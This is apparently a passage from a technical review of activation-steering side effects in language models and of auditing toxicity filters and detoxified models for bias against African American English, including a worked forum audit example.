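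Removing the overlap also seems to have made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. The 5.0 and 3.8 figures come from an earlier paper by the same group, so a change in the set-up may explain some of the drop.

Removing overlap is still reasonable when using several vectors at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that adding personality vectors fails because they interfere, and they propose another way of making them orthogonal. Whichever method developers choose, a cosine of zero doesn't prove that the traits are separate, so they can only confirm separation by checking the steered text.

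### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured steered text on a much larger scale, covering 67 behaviours of a chat assistant, including empathy, humour, giving examples, admitting uncertainty and keeping answers minimal. They made a vector for each behaviour and built a cross-effect matrix for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues built their matrix by putting style words in the prompt, whereas Ong and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the activations.

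For each vector, the model answered 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, in a separate request for each. It used a scale from 1 to 4 for most behaviours and yes or no for three. The researchers fitted a line to each score against steering strength. Each entry in the matrix is the total change from the lowest strength to the highest. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and only those behaviours count as steered.

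Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs were significantly coupled, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most of the changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were larger. On the smaller Gemma, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92, and steering towards analogies raised the score for being simple enough for a novice by 0.89. A random vector changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain these changes.

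#### Longer answers and shorter ones

A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from short, punchy answers to ones that show initiative, give examples and build up explanations step by step. Vectors for quite different behaviours mostly differ in how far they push the model towards either end.

Ong and colleagues argue that steering creates this pattern, because the main pattern in the same models' ordinary answers explains only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 64 per cent, which comes from raw changes in score and so gives more weight to behaviours whose scores vary widely. The 9 to 10 per cent comes from correlations, which weight every behaviour equally.

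Their appendix has figures on the same footing. It reports an effective number of patterns,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one pattern's share of the variance. Five equal patterns would give 5. With every behaviour weighted equally, N is 4.6 to 4.9 for steered changes and 28.9 to 31.9 for ordinary answers. An N of 4.6 means that the largest share can't be above 47 per cent, since 1/0.47² is already less than 4.6. The fair contrast is therefore at most 47 per cent against about 10, which is still large.

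Some of what remains probably comes from noise. Each entry in the steering matrix averages nearly 2,000 answers, whereas the figures for ordinary text come from single answers, and random differences between single answers make the data appear to contain more patterns. Better evidence for the claim is that the two main patterns hardly resemble each other, with rank correlations of only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.19 on the three models between the weights they give to the 67 behaviours. Steering seems to push behaviour into fewer patterns than ordinary text has, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Averaging many unsteered answers to each prompt before computing the correlations could show how much less.

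How much a vector lengthens the answers strongly predicts its position on the pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94. The pattern remains when the researchers adjust the judge's scores for length, so the longer answers do contain more examples and explanation. Word counts are therefore a useful first check when steering for a style, because they are easy to measure and a large change suggests that many other behaviours have changed too. They can still miss some changes, since roughly half of the significant couplings come mostly from something other than the main pattern.

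#### Effects that reverse

Two behaviours often affect each other differently. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering the smaller Gemma model to be thorough made it admit more uncertainty, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

Cosine similarity can't predict such effects, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. It also predicts coupling poorly in general, explaining 6 per cent of the variation on the smaller Gemma, 1 per cent on the larger one and 19 per cent on Qwen. The best of several refined versions reached 23 per cent, but the researchers chose the best version for each model after seeing the results, so the figure would probably be lower in real use.

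### Forecasting a side effect

The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, which is too many for most developers. Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict side effects using 1,300 to 2,000 answers generated without steering.

They first trained a probe for each behaviour, a simple formula that estimates the judge's score from the activations a few layers above the place where the vector goes in. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. To forecast how vector v will change behaviour j, they move the vector up through the layers and apply the probe r:

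predicted effect = (Wv) · r

In the politeness example, the corrected vector contains no positivity when it enters the model. If W maps each unit of politeness to 0.9 units of politeness and 0.3 of positivity a few layers later, the positivity probe will detect the 0.3, and the forecast will be that positivity rises. W may map a unit of positivity to no politeness, so the forecasts can be asymmetric, as the real effects are.

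For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. In the appendix, plain cosine similarity gets 66 to 75 per cent on the same kind of test, and the difference between it and the method is too small to rule out chance. The method is better than cosine similarity at ranking all the side effects of a vector, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. It also works for behaviours that have no reliable vector of their own.

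The forecast is poor at finding the largest effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the effects that were actually large, although it got the direction of nearly all of those right. Some behaviours change whichever vector is used, so the effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which one is steered. A developer who has measured a few vectors already knows which behaviours these are and should test them every time. The forecast can suggest others to test.

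All these results depend on the judge. A second judge from another company agreed closely with the first, but a human check gave weaker support. One of the researchers rated 15 of the main behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. Agreement reached the researchers' pass mark on only four behaviours, including empathy.

### Repairing the text with a second vector

One can also add a second vector to undo the damage, instead of cleaning the first. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They steered the models' answers to 11 sets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take a small reward now or a larger one later, and examined the effect on the writing.

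A judge model described how steered and unsteered answers differed, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what to look for. It named 1,028 properties. A researcher merged these into 26, and 15 remained after a check against human ratings of 120 pairs of answers. The 15 include formality, ambiguity, emotional tone, use of evidence and depth of reasoning. The judge scored each property as 0 (absent), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong).

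Steering caused a significant change in 424 of 495 tests, which covered three models, 11 sets of questions and 15 properties. With so many answers, the direction of the changes is more informative than their significance. Ambiguity rose in 94 per cent of its tests and contradiction in 91 per cent, though both remained rare. Formality fell in 46 per cent but rose in 30 per cent, so the paper's summary that steered text is "less formal" is true only on balance.

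Ambiguity and contradiction may be damage from steering rather than couplings between styles. When asked to agree to a deceptive plan, the steered Llama answered "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case." Models don't learn that style from human writing, and it looks like the result of steering the model between two answers. The eight strengths include steering both towards and away from each behaviour, and a change that appears in both directions is more likely to be damage than a link between styles. Weaker steering should reduce damage, but a real coupling has to be counteracted.

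The repair works like this. The researchers take unsteered answers that the judge scored 2 for formality and others that it scored 0, and subtract the average activations to get a formality vector d. If steering with vector b has made the text informal, they add some formality back:

h′ = h + αb + k|α|d

In one example, Llama was asked how much of a lottery win it would give away. The steered model's answer began, "I'm a helpful assistant, but I'm also a bit of a trickster". Adding the formality vector made the answer businesslike again.

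They tried adding d at the same layer as b, at a different layer, and at the same layer after subtracting its overlap with b. All three worked about equally well. There was almost no overlap to subtract, because the cosine between the two kinds of vector was close to zero in the middle layers where they steered the model. The cosine grew in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers recreate a link that wasn't present where the vector was added.

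#### How good is the repair?

The study reports that the second vector restored the original score in 78 per cent of cases, and that about 93 per cent of those repaired answers kept the steered behaviour. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 72 per cent of all cases had both. Restoring formality on Qwen while keeping the behaviour was much harder. Formality was restored in 82 per cent of cases, but only 61 per cent of those kept the behaviour, so half of all attempts achieved both.

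The cases were extreme by design, since steering had moved each one from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. This could make the repair look better than it is. Some answers received an extreme score only because the judge made a mistake, and a new answer would tend to get a more ordinary score even without a repair. The risk is real for formality, where the judge and the human rater agreed only weakly on the scores themselves (a kappa of 0.29). The selection could also make the repair look worse than it is, because an extreme case has to move two full points to count as repaired, while many milder ones might need only a small change.

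The search for the right strength more clearly inflates the success rate. The researchers raised k step by step and stopped at the first value that gave the original score, which allowed seven to nine attempts per answer. If each attempt had a 15 per cent chance of getting the right score by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one of seven would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Attempts on the same answer aren't independent, so the effect of luck must be smaller. The 78 per cent figure also uses the best of the three methods for each property, model and direction. Repeating the search with a random vector in place of d would show how much of the success is luck.

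The results differ between properties by more than chance alone can explain. The repair worked in 93 per cent of cases for evaluative language and in 48 per cent for repetition. Reducing the depth of reasoning succeeded 96 per cent of the time and restoring it only 63 per cent, which makes sense because it is easier to stop a model from explaining than to make it explain well. In a manual check of 484 repaired answers, 74 per cent had no obvious defect, and the most common fault was repetition.

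A developer would also have to choose k without knowing the right answer for each text. Steering had not made every reply informal, so adding the formality vector to all of them would make some too formal. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require an extra step to detect which outputs need repair.

### Keeping a style from damaging the facts

*StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious side effect. When the researchers steered models to write like Shakespeare or like *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, the answers became less truthful. Their explanation is that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, are involved in both style and truth.

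StyliTruth trains probes to find the attention heads most sensitive to style and those most sensitive to truth. In heads that are in only one group, it steers only for that attribute. In shared heads, it finds the main directions in which stylised and ordinary answers differ, removes those directions from the differences between true and false answers, and uses what is left to steer for truth. It then steers for style and truth together, adjusting the strength for each token. The table shows results for the Chinese style on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The style score combines strength of style, preserved meaning and fluency. DRESS is an earlier method that isolates style but not truth.

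| Method | Style score | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| DRESS | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| StyliTruth without separation | 0.110 | 0.32 |
| StyliTruth | 0.155 | 0.50 |

Separating the two attributes improved the style but recovered only half of the lost accuracy, even though the system was also steering the model towards truth. Another method, LM-Steer, kept accuracy at 0.60, but mainly because it produced the requested style only 7.5 per cent of the time.

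Most of the accuracy figures are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 questions. If so, the gain from separation is 13 questions, which is fairly convincing. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in the Shakespeare style is only four questions, too few to be convincing. One of the answers printed to illustrate StyliTruth's accuracy also repeats the popular misconception that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat, which is the kind of error the test is meant to detect.

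MAT-Steer, a 2025 method for steering several attributes at once, also uses more than one vector. Shen and colleagues say it doesn't separate style from truth or examine how they interfere. They didn't test it, so their results don't show whether it works better than their own method. The remedies with measured results separate different things and have different drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it separates | Cost and remaining problem |
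|---|---|---|
| Vectors at right angles (Bhandari and colleagues) | Trait directions at the layer where they go in | Cheap, but the largest side effects fell by only 7 to 15 per cent and fluency may suffer |
| A second vector (Adarsh and colleagues) | One property of the text from the steered behaviour | Hundreds of scored texts per property, and steering becomes 11 to 14 per cent weaker |
| StyliTruth (Shen and colleagues) | Style from truth inside shared attention heads | Example pairs for both attributes, and half of the lost accuracy doesn't return |

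The second vector is probably the most practical of these for a company that wants a formal tone, because the company can choose the property and score its own texts. If factual accuracy matters more than tone, StyliTruth's results are a reason to try a prompt first.

### Effects beyond style

A change of style may come with a change in what the model is willing to say. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered for goals such as reducing hallucination and used 17 datasets to see what else changed. They measured side effects as the typical size of the change on everything that they weren't steering:

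side effects = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, which here includes sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent, so a reasoning benchmark would have missed nearly all of these changes, much as standard tests did in the warmth study.

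The direction of a change in one model is a poor guide to its direction in another. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering meant to change something else can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers should repeat their safety tests with the steering vector applied.

Two precautions reduced the side effects. The first rejects any vector that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, adds the vector only when the prompt resembles prompts where steering is needed. For most goals, this worked about as well as steering every prompt, or better, with fewer side effects. It worked poorly for steering against social bias, probably because the prompts that need steering there look like ordinary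 ones.

Conditional steering is less useful for tone, because a tone normally applies to every reply. But a company that steers for warmth could switch the vector off for factual questions, much as Shi and colleagues matched tone to task in training. Messages that are both factual and emotional would be difficult to handle, such as a factual question from someone who has just described a terrible week.

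## Auditing style control for harm to social groups

Communities differ in how they write, so a style can be linked to a community as well as to another style. Controlling that style then also changes how a system treats the community, which can do harm in three ways. A filter may remove the community's writing from a website or from training data. A model may process the community's writing less accurately and give worse replies. A request for a tone may bring in a stereotype, as when someone asks for a "street" voice and gets a parody of Black speech.

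The best-studied case is the link between toxicity and African American English. Toxicity usually means language rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, and developers want less of it. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Over 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

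### Labels that penalise a dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the link to the training data for toxicity classifiers. They studied two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that paid workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model trained on tweets' locations and US census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

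A classifier trained on the first collection gave these results on test tweets. White-aligned English is the researchers' term for wording typical of white users.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets without the "offensive" label that it called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Toxic tweets that it called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in the dialect, yet it labelled almost half of the inoffensive ones offensive. These mistakes had little effect on its accuracy because the collection contained few inoffensive dialect tweets. The error rate across all dialect tweets was 5.7 per cent, so inoffensive ones can't have made up more than about 12 per cent of them. They were probably scarce because the collectors had started by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. An auditor who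 compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for dialect speakers.

On 56 million other tweets, the classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 38.7 per cent for tweets in the dialect and 18.5 per cent for those in white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

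Some of the bias comes from what annotators are told. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5 per cent of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. This fell to 33.1 per cent when they also saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the labels depend on more than the text, but it doesn't prove that the lower figures are right, because workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

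Hiring annotators of different races may not be enough to fix this. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect their ratings of the dialect, but their scores on a scale of racist beliefs did.

One can also try to repair the classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect and barely affected performance. A small loss of measured performance is no reason to reject such a method, because a fairer classifier should disagree with biased labels.

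### What detoxified models lost

Developers used similar data to make text generators less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: further training on harmless comments, the guided decoding systems PPLM and GeDi, and a filter that returned the least toxic of ten attempts. They tested the models on harmless tweets in African American English and on white-aligned versions of the same tweets.

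The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the dialect as on the white-aligned versions. With strong guidance from GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity grows exponentially with the average loss per token, so the gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0. That is a large increase, but it doesn't mean the model wrote 400 times worse.

Human ratings show the damage more directly. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the text was worse after dialect prompts. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after dialect prompts as after white-aligned ones. When the prompt was a dialect tweet about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, PPLM's continuation was about heaven and Michigan. Speakers who get such replies have to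 switch to standard English to get relevant ones.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained others after removing documents with high toxicity scores. The strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents. Loss rose for every group they tested, but more for African American English than for white-aligned English, and more for text about actresses than for text about male actors. Among ethnic groups, the largest rise was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

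The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a widely used scorer that is now being retired. The table shows these scores alongside human ratings for the models' continuations of tweets in each dialect. The automatic figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores as toxic, while the human figure is an average rating, so the two shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Score | Model | African American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
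|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Automatic | Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

People saw almost no difference between the dialects, though with 100 samples per figure they could have missed a small one. A developer who trusted the automatic scores might filter more strictly and lose more of the dialect without any benefit. Group names also affected the automatic scores. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay".

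Both studies used models that are very small by current standards. Their results still matter because the damage came from scorers that wrongly rate text in a dialect as toxic, and using a larger generator doesn't fix that error.

### Stereotypes without any mention of race

A dialect can also change what a model predicts about the writer. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a tweet in African American or standard English, followed by words such as "A person who says this tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives and decisions. One set of tweets paired each African American English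 tweet with a standard English version of the same meaning, and another used unrelated tweets in each dialect.

In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases, respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the sizes of these gaps matter less than the fact that only the tweets could have caused them.

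"Rude" was the only adjective that ranked among the five most strongly associated with the dialect in all five model families. A model with this association could rate a courteous message as less polite because it is written in the dialect. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", so asking a model about a group is a poor test of how it treats the group's writing.

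Politeness scores can also be wrong when a group uses rudeness in a friendly way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier study in which many prominent American drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens use mock impoliteness to help each other cope with hostility, and a scorer based only on words counts it as real impoliteness.

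We have less direct evidence on tone prompts that produce caricatures. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web text contains parodies of African American English, and a model asked for a casual or "urban" voice could easily imitate them. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers flagged 35.2 per cent of the ordinary models' continuations of real dialect tweets as exaggerated. Those models only had to continue a tweet, so a prompt that names the dialect, or asks for a tone people associate with it, might produce more exaggeration.

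### How newer models do

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both standard and African American English.

| Question about the text or its author | Change in "yes" answers with the dialect |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points |
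| Educated speaker | −69 points |
| Hireable | −31 points |
| Anger | +15 points |
| Toxicity | +9 points |

All 19 models rated the dialect as less professional, and 18 rated it as more toxic. The link with professional tone is therefore much stronger than the link with toxicity. A company that used such a model to keep only "professional" training examples would discard nearly all the dialect.

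Some of the 77 points may come from informality instead of dialect. Törnberg made the dialect versions by adding features such as "gon'" and dropping the final "g" from "-ing", and many readers would find those spellings informal in any variety of English. A third version of each text, in casual standard English, would separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and casual spelling is a poor reason to think someone less educated.

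Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. WildGuard, one of the four models built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so it seems to have reacted to the word alone. Across the models, agreement with the community (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10, slightly below chance, to 0.30.

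The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas a system that returns only a flag has to classify the text without that information. WildGuard was also designed for requests to chatbots. But real moderators often lack this information too, so the errors would matter in practice.

Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma improved after the researchers added a statement to its prompt that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for hostile ones, so the change would probably let more abuse through.

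*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model which dialect it is reading increased bias, the opposite of what happened with Sap and colleagues' human annotators. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it first gave the standard English one.

Other parts of the pipeline also favour standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training sets, partly because of filters, and that reward models are about 4 per cent less accurate on it. In image generation, *Not Safe for All* (2026) traced unequal treatment to the text filters, since dialect had little effect on the image generator. One filter flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while another missed harmful ones. An audit therefore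 has to test each component and count both harmless prompts flagged and harmful prompts missed.

### Two tests of steering against bias

Steering a model means turning features in its activations up or down. For example, turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude talk about the bridge. Steering might also reduce a model's bias without retraining it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

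The new study covered 29 features related to social bias. The summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs* reports that steering sometimes had off-target effects, but that a feature for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming text quality. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that reducing bias in the same study worsened performance. Both descriptions could be right, because a model can write fluently and still answer more questions wrongly.

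Researchers name features after the text that activates them, so steering with a feature called "gender bias awareness" may not weaken the link between gender and occupation, which Hu and Li's biographies also contained. In an appendix, Durmus and colleagues (2024) show that Claude used both "she" and "he" when completing "I asked the nurse a question, and" without steering. Counting these pronouns before and after steering would show whether the feature weakens the link.

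*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning) reported that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models with only basic training. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, but the difference did not show in overall scores.

A score can hide this. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, and someone measures bias as the share of relevant completions that are stereotyped.

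| Completions | Before steering | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Against the stereotype | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Irrelevant | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Bias score | 50% | 31% | 42% |

In the last column, the score improves although the model produces as many stereotypes as before. Reporting all three counts would reveal this.

### A worked audit

Suppose a forum introduces a stricter filter to keep its tone civil. Its users post 9,500 harmless comments in a month, 950 of them in a dialect.

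| | Dialect | Other comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly removed | 152 (16%) | 342 (4%) | 494 (5.2%) |
| Remaining | 798 | 8,208 | 9,006 |

A dialect speaker who posts 20 harmless comments will lose about three of them, while another user who posts 20 will lose about one. Someone might miss this difference if they looked only at the overall error rate, which is 5.2 per cent, or at the dialect's share of the harmless comments, which falls from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent.

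Auditors first choose which groups and attributes to examine. The groups should include those that use the system and those that past errors have hurt, and members of each group should help choose the examples. The attributes are the target, here civility, and anything likely to change with it, such as formality, sentiment and stereotypes.

The next step is to compare errors for each group before and after the change, since some of the gap may be old. If E is the rate of wrongful removal, the extra harm to group g is

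extra harm = (E_after,g − E_before,g) − (E_after,others − E_before,others)

If the old filter wrongly removed 6 per cent of the dialect comments and 3 per cent of the others, the new one adds (16 − 6) − (4 − 3) = 9 percentage points to the gap between the two groups. The other 3 points were there before, and the forum should fix those too.

The forum also has to compare how much abuse the filter misses in each group. Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful removal and missed abuse both happen because systems classify messages by their words instead of by what the messages do. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and one system had its worst rates of both errors in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, and the team didn't test whether classifying by behaviour would work better. Still, the advice to check for both errors is sound, because a filter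 that ignored everything written in a dialect would never wrongly remove a comment in that dialect but would leave its speakers unprotected from abuse.

For a system that writes text, people who speak each dialect should rate its replies for relevance, accuracy and tone. Loss or perplexity is not a substitute. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

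−ln(ε) / n

A subject can therefore nearly disappear while the loss changes little. A filter that rejected 99 per cent of texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046. By comparison, the strictest training filter in Welbl and colleagues' results raised the loss on even the least toxic web text by 0.17.

Matched rewrites then help find the cause. The forum's dialect comments may cover more heated subjects, so a difference in removal rates doesn't prove that the filter reacts to dialect. If the filter removes a dialect comment but keeps a standard English version with the same meaning, the wording must be responsible.

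The forum should decide what gap it will accept before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. It might require that no group's rate of wrongful removals or missed abuse be more than 2 percentage points above everyone else's. It should also decide whether to limit the difference between rates or their ratio. If a looser filter wrongly removed 8 per cent of dialect comments and 2 per cent of others, the difference would halve to 6 points, but the ratio would still be four. In Welbl and colleagues' automatic scores, strict filtering narrowed the difference between dialects from 0.13 to 0.08, while the ratio rose from 1.2 to 1.6.

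The limit also determines how much data the audit needs. With 100 harmless comments from each group, the estimate of the 12-point gap would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a problem. Showing that a gap is under 2 points takes far more data. If the true rates were 5 and 4 per cent, the forum would need about 3,300 harmless comments from each group, or more than three months of dialect comments.

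When an audit compares many groups, the gap between the best and worst measured results is rarely zero, even if the system treats every group equally. Suppose the true error rate is 10 per cent in each of eleven languages, and the audit tests 100 comments in each. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 or 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates. Sabadin and colleagues warn about this inflation and recommend allowing for it when reporting the gap.

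### Problems with the method, and some replies

A matched rewrite may not keep the original's meaning. Changing "he be working" to "he is working" turns a habit into something happening now, and a model that translates thousands of tweets will make subtler mistakes. Native speakers should check a sample, as three did for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. All three agreed on whether the versions meant the same thing in 91.3 per cent of cases. It also helps to test unmatched texts, as Hofmann and colleagues did, because real users of different dialects also differ in what they write about.

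A second rewrite in the same dialect is just as important. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had six models label the sentiment of dialect tweets, their standard English translations, and translations of those back into the dialect. It concludes that dialect determines the label for 13 to 48 per cent of posts, counting only posts where the original and the back-translation got the same label. Combining the paper's figures gives a rough estimate of how often the label changed between those two versions.

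| Model | Label changes within the dialect | Label changes between dialect and standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | about 3% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 47% | 53% |

Gemma's answers seem to change in response to the dialect. Llama's answers change after almost any rewording, so its high figure is weak evidence of dialect bias. Without the second rewrite, Llama would have looked like the most biased of the six models.

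Guessing who belongs to a group is unreliable as well as intrusive. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended". In Sap and colleagues' data, the dialect estimate correlated at only 0.21 with whether people described themselves as African American, which explains about 4 per cent of the variation. An audit can avoid most of this problem by labelling the dialect of a text rather than the identity of its author. Where identity matters, volunteers can state it themselves. Sap and colleagues also used self-reported identity, and their classifier still rated tweets by African American authors as offensive 1.5 times as often.

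Finally, the easiest way to treat groups equally is to remove every sign of them from the text, for example by translating all dialect into standard English before scoring it, or by training a chatbot never to use the dialect. This might equalize error rates, but it would also erase the group's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect.

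A toxicity or politeness score should stay the same when only the dialect changes. A writing assistant should leave the user's dialect alone unless asked to change it. For models that "correct" it anyway, the same paper tested a steering vector that points from standard English towards the dialect. Given a dialect text and two possible continuations, the steered models chose the one in the dialect 18 to 24 points more often. Native speakers flagged 5.1 per cent of the steered text as exaggerated, compared with 35.2 per cent without steering.

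The gain for Gemma is doubtful because the paper gives two unsteered rates, 63.4 per cent in one test and 42.9 per cent in another, and the steered rate was 61.0 per cent. As a side effect, steering raised Phi-3's perplexity on standard English by 19 per cent.

A model can preserve a user's voice without adopting it. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs because it has no identity, even though members of the targeted group can use them safely. A forum could reasonably leave up a comment containing such a slur when a member of that group wrote it, while keeping the word out of its own chatbot's replies.
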